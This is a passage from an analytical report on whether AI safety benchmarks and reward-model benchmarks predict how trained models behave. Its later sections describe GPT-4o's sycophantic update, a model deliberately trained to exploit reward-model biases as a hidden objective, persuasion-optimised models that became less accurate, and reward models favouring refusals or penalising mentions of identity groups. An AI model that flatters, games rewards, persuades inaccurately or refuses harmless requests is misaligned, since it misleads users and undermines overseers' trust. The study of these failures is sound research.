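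Safety benchmarks also rank the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk and likewise finds that a lead on one does not carry over to the others.

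Of the 18 models that completed three of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out. But on R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell if records of agents' actions are safe, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it fails the tasks. That can't fully explain Llama's score, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a hard science test and had one of the lower safety scores on AgentHarm.

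R-Judge has a problem of its own. Its headline metric, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that a model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right). A model that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. This is another case of the refuse-everything problem, since a buyer who looked only at F1 would rank the model that labels everything unsafe above those five.

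Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. An agent's willingness to do harm and its skill at spotting harm are different things, so there is little reason to expect tests of them to produce the same ranking. The mistake is to use one score as a substitute for the others. Wang and colleagues did find the expected agreement between two tests that measure harmful compliance. After they adjusted for ability, AgentHarm and the jailbreak test had a correlation of 0.72. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but most benchmark builders don't provide convergent evidence of this kind. The evidence supports a narrower name for such scores, such as "resistance to harmful requests", better than it supports "safety".

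Their study also gives a reason to distrust small comparisons, including some of their own. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They ran each model only once on each benchmark and describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### Whether a link with ability matters

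Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a test can be useful even if more capable models do better on it, because those models may really be safer in some respects. A model that knows more chemistry is better placed to warn someone not to mix bleach with ammonia. *LPS-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence from long computer tasks, where models that were better at following instructions generally acted more safely. Its safety rate excludes failed runs, so a model can't appear safe just because it is incompetent, as it can on AgentHarm. However, ability alone was not enough, and open-weight models still acted on unchecked assumptions.

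Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that safety properties correlated with capability will probably improve as models do. They therefore want safety researchers to work on problems that making models larger won't solve. But they don't accept that developers should present these improvements as progress in safety research, or that overall risk falls as capability rises. The larger models that scored higher on TruthfulQA also had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

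How much the correlation between safety scores and general ability matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two models wants the one that gives fewer false answers, and has little reason to care whether safety research or a bigger training run made the difference. A funder judging whether a safety team's method works does need to separate the two. The funder can ask the team to apply the method to one model and compare the scores before and after. If the method leaves general ability unchanged, a benchmark whose scores correlate with ability across models can still show whether the method worked.

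Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule of this kind would last. They point out that early metrics in research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures controlled for general ability, but later work drifted towards metrics that didn't. This is a strong objection to using such benchmarks on public leaderboards, where companies compare models of different sizes. It applies less to an evaluator who controls the experiment, as a government institute would if it tested the same model with and without a new safeguard.

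Even if a truthfulness score were uncorrelated with general ability, the hospital would still need to know whether the test's questions resemble the ones its patients ask, and whether models that score well make fewer mistakes on the wards.

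## Does a higher reward-model score produce a better trained model?

Researchers can check a reward-model benchmark more easily than a truthfulness score, which would take years to compare with mistakes on hospital wards. They use several reward models to train policies or pick answers, then compare the results with the benchmark's scores. Two teams did this in October 2024 and a third in 2025. The correlations they found range from 0.87 to below zero, mostly because they compared different sorts of reward model and used them in different ways.

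### Ten reward models, each the standard in turn

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the gold standard, as Gao and colleagues had done. They made ten reward models from one pool of about 112,000 preference labels, reversing a different share of the labels for each. These reward models and the ten policies trained with them all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 comparisons. A reward model's accuracy was how often it ranked RewardBench's pairs of answers the same way as the gold standard.

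They wanted to predict policy regret, which is how much a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward model:

regret = (J_max − J) / (J_max − J_min)

J is the average gold score of the trained policy's answers. J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Nobody can find those two extremes in practice, so the team used a substitute, the normalised drop ratio:

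ratio = (J_proxy − J_start) / (J_gold − J_start)

Suppose the starting policy has an average gold score of 1.0. Training on the gold reward model raises it to 3.0, and training on the imperfect one raises it to 2.5. The ratio is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, so the imperfect model produced three quarters of the possible gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means training made the policy worse.

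More accurate reward models generally gave better results. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N, with N = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. This means the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% of the time with PPO, ignoring ties.

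Finding the single best reward model was harder. Wen and colleagues noted where the policy from the most accurate of the nine reward models ranked, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy, 0.5 if its policy always came second, and about 0.31 if the developer chose a reward model at random. The actual average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

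A KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable overall. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 at β = 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at β = 0.1. But the most accurate reward model was less likely to produce the best policy, and its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38. The main experiment used the same reward models, also without a penalty, but found a correlation of 0.61 rather than 0.48. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a change of 0.1 in these correlations may not mean much.

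### Making accuracy a better predictor

The simplest improvement was to test each prompt with five answers instead of two. Measuring accuracy over all ten pairs of answers raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Other ways of comparing the two rankings of the five answers did slightly better, with a best result of 0.69 for PPO. These gains are small compared with the variation between test sets. For a fixed total number of answers, using more answers per prompt was usually better than using more prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, using more answers per prompt helped with best-of-N but made no clear difference with PPO.

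Testing on the policy's own answers helped less than Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest. For PPO, switching from RewardBench's original answers to the policy's own raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. For best-of-N, the same switch lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64. This may be because Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of answers, whereas these ten reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong.

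The quality of the answers mattered more. Pairs with a middling answer and a poor one were the most useful for predicting best-of-N results. For PPO, the most useful pairs had a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, towards answers that the gold model ranks highly.

The prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. A reward model's accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with its results on maths in best-of-N, but only 0.15 in PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO because they all update the same policy. Accuracy also became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results as GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts.

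Even a perfect measurement of accuracy might not be enough. Suppose that a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. A standard result for correlated normal variables then gives the share of the apparent gain that is real:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

In the best-of-N experiments, reward models with the same accuracy often weren't equally good, so their errors evidently weren't just random noise. If they had been, half of the gain in a reward model's score would have been a gain in the gold score at 75% accuracy, and about 90% of it at 90% accuracy. When the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly fell however hard the team optimised. But when it was the one trained with 15% of its labels reversed, the gold score eventually fell with nearly every other reward model, including some of similar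 accuracy.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

A gold reward model may have faults of its own, so Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the trained policies. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench scored every answer. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one, and a random draw, the same for all nine, picked the rejected one from the lower-ranked answers. DPO then trained a copy of the base model on each set of pairs, so the nine policies differed only in which reward model had supplied the labels.

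For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, voted on the results. The 12,190 votes gave the best policy a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the site's usual scale, a 44-point gap means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. The untrained base model was rated 1178. Five of the nine reward models produced policies rated higher than that, and the other four produced policies rated slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Doing well on RewardBench therefore didn't guarantee an improvement over the base model.

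The researchers then looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted these ratings. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions, in subjects such as maths and coding, with 32 answers per prompt. They tried 12 measures across 12 domains.

Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings best. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 models in the right order had almost no correlation with the ratings. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it checks each pair separately, while a ranking of models averages over many pairs. A reward model's results in its weaker categories also predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. Of the correctness tests,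 maths was the most predictive.

The benchmark's headline correlation with the ratings was 0.77, while RewardBench's was negative. With only nine policies, a rough 95% interval for 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Even that interval is too favorable, because the researchers compared many measures on the same nine results, and the best one will look good partly by luck. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website, so the benchmark may predict less well for a developer with different users. Frick and colleagues limit the result to one base model and to DPO, and note that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

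All nine reward models scored high on RewardBench, so the experiment couldn't show whether the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. The negative result shows only that the ranking among high-scoring models was not useful for this kind of training.

### RewardBench 2 with best-of-16

Malik and colleagues covered a much wider range of quality. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model from Ai2, wrote 16 answers to each test prompt, and 113 reward models each picked a favourite. The team marked the picks on seven tasks:

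- GSM8K and MATH, which are sets of maths problems
- HumanEval+, which tests programming
- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems
- PopQA, which tests factual recall
- IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions
- AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to open-ended requests

The correlation between the RewardBench 2 average and the average on these tasks was 0.87. Factuality scores were the best single predictor, and Maths scores predicted results well on both maths and programming. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the fact that none of the tasks needed those skills.

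Using a fairly weak model to write the answers helped the experiment. The team also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers from those models were right that it hardly mattered which answer a reward model picked. The 0.87 figure therefore applies where the answers vary in quality. A developer whose model already gets most of the tasks right would gain less from choosing the reward model carefully.

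### Seventeen reward models with PPO

The PPO experiment used 17 of the team's own reward models, again with Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy, and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The team measured success by the average score on nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. They left out HumanEval because it overlaps with HumanEval+, and DROP because its answers were hard to extract. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a DPO-trained version averaged 60.3. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, from a range of training settings.

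| No. | Built from | Preference labels | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
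| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
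| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The paper doesn't state the correlation between the benchmark and PPO columns, but simple arithmetic on its data gives it. Writing x for the RewardBench 2 score and y for the PPO result:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For all 17 reward models, the averages are 56.6 and 57.1, and the correlation is r = 1,118 / √(5,256 × 464) = 1,118 / 1,562 = 0.72. On its own, this would look like good evidence that the benchmark predicts training results.

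Reward model 12 contributes 966 of the 1,118 because its benchmark score is 50.5 below average and its PPO result is 19.1 below average. Leaving it out lowers the correlation to 0.21. Leaving out all three reward models that were trained on reversed labels (10 to 12) gives a correlation of −124 / √(568 × 52) = −0.72.

### Why the correlation reverses

The 14 remaining reward models fall into two groups. Numbers 1 to 9 started from a Tulu model and were trained on labels that included Tulu's own, and the PPO runs used the same Tulu prompts. Numbers 13 to 17 differ from the policy in one of those respects. The first group averaged 60.6 on the benchmark, and its policies averaged 60.1. The second group averaged 69.4 on the benchmark, but its policies averaged 56.4. This difference between the groups accounts for about 83% of the −124.

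Within the first group, the benchmark score made almost no difference. Scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the PPO results all lay between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between the two is −0.26, with a rough 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so the data don't show whether a higher score helps or harms. Reward models 4 and 7 had the same base model, labels, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet the policies trained with them finished 0.8 points apart. That is two thirds of the range of PPO results, so much of the variation within the group may be chance.

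The −0.72 correlation depends on which reward models the team chose to test, so it doesn't show that better reward models generally train worse policies. The team deliberately included mismatched reward models, and these happened to have high benchmark scores. With fewer mismatched models, or with low-scoring ones, the figure would have been different. The original RewardBench gives a similar reversal, a correlation of −0.81 across the same 14 reward models, so the problem isn't peculiar to RewardBench 2.

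The effect of lineage, meaning the chain of models from which a model was trained, is clearest in reward models 2, 13 and 14, which used the same labels, learning rate and number of passes. Number 2 started from Tulu 8B SFT, the same model as the policy, and its policy reached 60.4. The other two started from Llama 8B Instruct, and their policies reached only 54.5 and 55.8, barely above the starting 54.1, even though these two reward models had higher benchmark scores. Changing the labels lowered the policy's score less. Reward model 17 matches number 2 except that it learned only from Skywork's labels, and its policy reached 58.5.

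Lineage here means more than sharing a base model, since Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu 8B SFT both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and that was not enough for good results. Reward models 1 and 3 did well even though they started from a later stage of Tulu's training. The experiment can't show how more distantly related models would perform, because the team used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

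Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models could judge Tulu's answers well, since they ranked first, second and third of the 17 in the best-of-16 test, which used answers from the same Tulu model. The problem may be how they scored answers that the policy wrote only later in training, or the size of the gaps between scores, which doesn't affect best-of-N. When the team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty of 0.0325, the policies still lagged. For the training objective, that change is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5, so a small difference in scale is an unlikely explanation, but a large one remains possible.

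Best-of-16 shows no such reversal. The correlation between the benchmark and the best-of-16 results is 0.91 across the 17 reward models, and still 0.65 without models 10 to 12.

Lineage also helps explain the results of the other two studies. Wen and colleagues built all their reward models from the same language model as the policy and varied only the quality of the labels, so differences in lineage could not affect the ranking. Frick and colleagues chose strong reward models from several families. Their policies were all Llama models, and the three rated lowest were trained using reward models built on Gemma, InternLM2 and Nemotron. But another reward model built on InternLM2 ranked third of nine, so lineage can't explain the whole order. It may matter less for DPO than for PPO.

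### Judges and newer algorithms

Many newer experiments replace the scoring model with a judge. *R-Align* (2026) compares judges' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained with those judges through RLHF. On HelpSteer3, one of its benchmarks, the judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and their correlation with policy performance was only 0.37. This resembles the flat stretch in the PPO results, where the reward models good enough to be worth using had accuracies too close to distinguish them.

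A second measure, based on a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, had correlations between 0.92 and 0.96 across three benchmarks. The idea is plausible, because a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason may well get the next one wrong. But the test was favourable to the measure, because the paper's own method had trained some of the judges in the comparison to give better reasons.

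*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked policies trained with small judges of 1.7 billion parameters. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from the judges used to train them, but their ratings from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. Those ratings collapsed for policies trained with judges that didn't reason first, while policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and then declined more gently.

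Raychev and colleagues found the opposite order for peak ratings, but their gold judge didn't reason before rating, whereas gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model. In both studies, the policies that rated higher were trained with the same type of judge that rated them, so it is unclear whether reasoning judges train better policies. Human comparisons would be more convincing than another model's ratings.

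Judges' tied ratings are a particular problem for GRPO. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge's rating adds nothing to the ranking if it is the same for every answer in a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes two measures of ties: the share of pairs with equal rewards and the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If a judge rates four answers 7, 7, 8 and 8, two of the six pairs are tied, but the policy can still learn from the group. Ordinary benchmark accuracy can miss such ties, as it can low reward variance.

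### Choosing a reward model

A low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model. In the PPO experiment, the reward model that scored 22.1 left the policy about where it started, and the one that scored 6.1 made it much worse. The nine well-matched reward models that scored 49.8 or more all improved the policy's performance by at least 5 points. The experiment doesn't show exactly where results begin to suffer, because it has no well-matched reward model between 41.4 and 49.8, and the exact cut-off won't carry over to other policies and tasks.

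For best-of-N, a developer can also use the score to choose among reward models, preferably giving more weight to the domains closest to the intended use. The developer can then check the choice with little compute by storing one set of answers to prompts with known solutions and comparing how often each reward model selects a correct answer.

The highest-scoring reward model on a benchmark may be the wrong choice for training, as reward model 13 was in the PPO experiment. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe, meaning its labels and training settings, to their own model instead of downloading the finished version. A developer with several decent candidates still needs trial runs to choose between them. One run each would not reliably separate candidates whose policies differ by less than a point, given the 0.8-point difference between reward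 models 4 and 7.

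## Do reward-model safety scores track safe behaviour?

Trial runs like these can show which policy is better at maths, coding or following instructions, but not whether a policy will help someone commit a crime or encourage a user in a bad decision. For a quick answer on safety, a developer may look at each reward model's score on a benchmark's safety items. Those items test how a reward model ranks prepared answers, and there is little direct evidence that the ranking predicts what a policy trained with that reward model does.

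### What the safety items test

RewardBench's Safety section has 740 pairs, and in 490 of them the right answer is a refusal. Lambert and colleagues took 200 of these from an Ai2 dataset of dangerous and offensive requests, and the rest from two existing test sets for language models, XSTest (154) and Do-Not-Answer (136). In the other 250 pairs, also from XSTest, the request is harmless but contains an alarming word, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, and the right answer responds to the question.

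The section's score combines these two skills, so it can hide an imbalance between them. A reward model that always preferred a refusal would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%. Three of the 20 leading open models in June 2024 scored between 65.8 and 69.2, little or no better than always preferring a refusal. Higher scores can be ambiguous too. If one reward model got all 490 refusal pairs and 130 of the 250 harmless ones right, and another got 370 and all 250, both would score 83.8%. But RLHF with the first could produce a policy that refuses many harmless questions, while RLHF with the second could produce one that answers some dangerous questions. Lambert and colleagues also report accuracy on each subset, which distinguishes the two cases.

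Malik and colleagues based the 450 safety items in RewardBench 2 on CoCoNot, an earlier classification of requests that a model should decline in whole or in part. In one item, a user asks for a detailed guide to making a tattoo gun at home. In the right answer, the model declines and warns of infection, scarring and disease. The three wrong answers all include a guide, and one describes the project as "exciting and fun".

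People could reasonably disagree about whether refusing is the best response to this item. Someone set on making the device can probably find instructions elsewhere, so explaining how infections spread and suggesting a licensed tattooist might protect the user better. None of the four answers does this, so the item can't show how a reward model would score such an answer.

In every item in the domain, the correct answer holds back and the other three comply, although Malik and colleagues describe the domain as a test of correct compliance as well as correct refusal. A reward model that preferred any refusal to any compliant answer would therefore score close to 100%, even though it would also prefer refusing a nurse's question about overdoses. This makes the newer benchmark less able than the older one to detect unnecessary refusals.

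The wrong answers also differ from the right one in more than compliance. Most recent language models refuse these requests, so the team got compliant answers from small or old models, such as Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and from dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, which they chose for its low safety. They also jailbroke models with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A reward model may therefore rank the refusal first because the other answers are poor, even if it detects no harm in them. One of the tattoo guides asks for a needle of "12mm or larger", which is absurd if it means the thickness. For requests about private information, the prompts told the models to make up the details, so any address they give for a famous person is false.

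The top Safety scores leave little room for improvement. The best three of the 21 leading models in the paper scored 96.9, 96.7 and 96.4, so the top model got about 14 of the 450 items wrong. The margin of error at that level is about 1.6 points either way, too wide to rank the three.

In its favour, the score doesn't simply follow the size of the reward model, whereas many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied followed the size of the language model. When Malik and colleagues used both Tulu's and Skywork's preference labels, their reward model built on Llama 70B Instruct did better overall than the one built on Llama 8B Instruct (76.1 against 72.8) but slightly worse on Safety (88.4 against 89.6). The choice of labels seemed to matter more. Malik and colleagues compared the reward models with the best overall averages for each of five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.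 In each case, the one trained on Skywork's labels scored between 5 and 9 points higher on Safety than the one trained on Tulu's. The length of training mattered too. A reward model built on Qwen with Tulu's labels scored 88.0 on Safety after one pass through the data and 78.4 after two.

### From a ranking to a refusal

To check whether a better safety score means a safer policy, researchers could train a policy with each of several reward models and count how often each policy helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Malik and colleagues didn't do this. None of the seven tasks in their best-of-16 experiment tests safety. They don't name the nine tasks they used to evaluate the PPO policies and report only the average score, so their results couldn't show a change in safe behaviour even if one of those tasks measured it.

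General performance is a poor substitute for that check. In their results for different training settings, Malik and colleagues report Safety scores for several reward models from the PPO experiment, all built from Tulu 8B SFT with Tulu's labels.

| Reward model in the PPO experiment | Safety score | Policy's average on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82.2 | 59.6 |
| 8 | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 64.9 | 60.2 |

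Reward model 9 ranked a harmful answer first on 35% of the safety items, yet the policy trained with it had a slightly higher average on the nine tasks than the policy trained with reward model 6. The policy trained with reward model 8 had the highest average of all 17. A developer who chose a reward model by these averages could easily pick one that often ranks harmful answers first.

The paper does report one link between a reward model's safety score and the behaviour of the language model it was built from. Tulu's safety fell between its SFT stage and its later DPO and RL stages, and reward models built from those stages and trained on both Tulu's and Skywork's labels scored 89.8, 86.0 and 86.4 on Safety. Malik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reward models inherit abilities from their base models. However, the scores were 81.1, 81.3 and 81.8 with Tulu's labels alone, and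 88.0, 90.4 and 89.3 with Skywork's alone. The fall appears in only one of the three comparisons, so it is weak evidence even for inheritance.

Even a correct ranking may not produce a safe policy, because under a KL penalty the size of the gap between scores matters as well as their order. Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the refusal higher by a gap g. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy has:

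odds of refusing = (0.1 / 0.9) × exp(g / β)

At β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main PPO runs, a gap of 0.1 gives refusal odds of 0.82, so the policy refuses 45% of the time. A gap of 0.5 gives a refusal rate above 99.9%. Both reward models would get full marks on a benchmark item about this request, even though the one with the smaller gap would produce a policy that complies more than half the time. Even the larger gap helps only if training includes enough requests of this kind.

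Wen and colleagues come closest to checking a safety score against a trained policy. They compared their ten reward models' accuracy on each type of prompt with how well the policies did on safety prompts.

| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with best-of-N results on safety prompts | Correlation with PPO results on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Chat Hard | 0.71 | 0.52 |
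| Code | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Chat | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Maths | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Accuracy on Safety predicted results on safety prompts no better than accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of trick questions unrelated to refusals. With PPO, accuracy on Safety also predicted results on ordinary chat prompts (0.61) better than results on safety prompts. This is expected because the ten reward models differed only in their share of reversed labels, and a reward model with more of these is likely to be worse at most things. The correlations are good evidence that safety accuracy detects a generally bad reward model, but they don't show that it detects anything specific to safety.

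The experiment also did not measure safe behaviour. Each policy's result was a score from whichever of the ten models was serving as the gold standard, including those with many reversed labels. A policy could score well while complying with harmful requests if the gold model scored such answers highly.

### The GPT-4o update

A model can behave harmfully even when the user requests nothing forbidden. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, or inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version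 on Monday.

During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

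OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its signals, but a made-up example shows how adding a signal can change a model's behaviour even if the other signals work as before. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer gets 2.0 from the primary signal and 0.2 from the feedback signal, and a flattering answer gets 1.5 and 1.0. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 1.82 to 1.45. If each signal has half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.25 to 1.10. The switch happens when the primary signal's weight drops below about 62%. A benchmark would give the primary reward model the same score before and after the weights changed, because that reward model is the same.

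The finished model also passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were positive.

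OpenAI calls its account of the cause an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removed the feedback signal and retrained the model. It also reports no score on RewardBench or any similar benchmark, so we can't tell from this case whether such a score would have fallen. But the safety items described above seem unlikely to have caught the problem, because they test whether a reward model scores refusals of harmful requests above compliance, and the user with the restaurant plan made no such request. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

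### Exploited biases and persuasive replies

GPT-4o's sycophancy was unintended, but in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit the faults of reward models. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, first taught the model about a list of biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others on the list, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so.

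A policy that had learned only the specific behaviours it was rewarded for would not be expected to do this. The result suggests that a model can learn the more general aim of producing whatever it believes reward models score highly. If that happened in ordinary training, developers could not solve the problem by fixing each bias as they found it, and a reward model's accuracy on refusals would be weak evidence of the policy's aim. But the researchers invented the biases and designed the training to produce this outcome, so the study shows that such a model is possible, not that RLHF commonly creates one.

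A reward model can also cause harm when it accurately predicts what it was trained to predict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a study from UK AISI and several universities, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in which 19 language models argued about political issues. In one condition, a reward model trained to predict which reply would be most persuasive selected among candidate replies, much as in best-of-N. Training models for persuasion in ways like this made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

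The reward model in that study had no term for truth, so nothing in it favoured an accurate reply over a more convincing false one. People who click a thumbs-up button may create a similar incentive, since they can reward a convincing answer without knowing whether it is right. RewardBench 2 tests accuracy under Factuality rather than Safety, so a developer worried about misleading answers should look at both scores, though neither measures persuasion.

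### Values that the safety items don't measure

Another way to study a reward model is to use it to score a very wide range of answers, which can reveal preferences that nobody thought to write a test item about. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten high-ranking reward models from RewardBench's leaderboard. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

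The researchers also compared the reward models with people's choices on EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items from 12,515 users. The average Kendall correlation between a reward model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, which means they put about 64% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

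Some of the largest differences between human and reward-model rankings involved sex and identity. People ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and 5,913th for the reward models. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If labellers often reject answers that mention a group in a hateful way, a reward model may learn to give a low score to any mention of that group.

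Another of their results fits this explanation. They searched for short strings of tokens that a small Gemma-based reward model would score very low, and found "Jews" among the low-scoring answers to both "what is the greatest thing ever?" and "what is the worst thing ever?" If the scores reflected a negative view of the group, the word should have scored higher as an answer to the second question. The model seems instead to have penalised the mention itself. The researchers worry that policies trained with such reward models could avoid naming these groups even in harmless contexts.

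High safety scores don't rule out low rankings for identity terms. Four of the ten reward models in the audit are also among the leaders listed in the RewardBench 2 paper, with Safety scores from 91.8 to 96.9, including the highest on that list. If harmlessness training caused the low rankings, it could improve a reward model's score on refusals while worsening its treatment of identity terms. The audit can't show whether this happened, because the published ranks are averages over ten models and the researchers couldn't trace them to particular training data.

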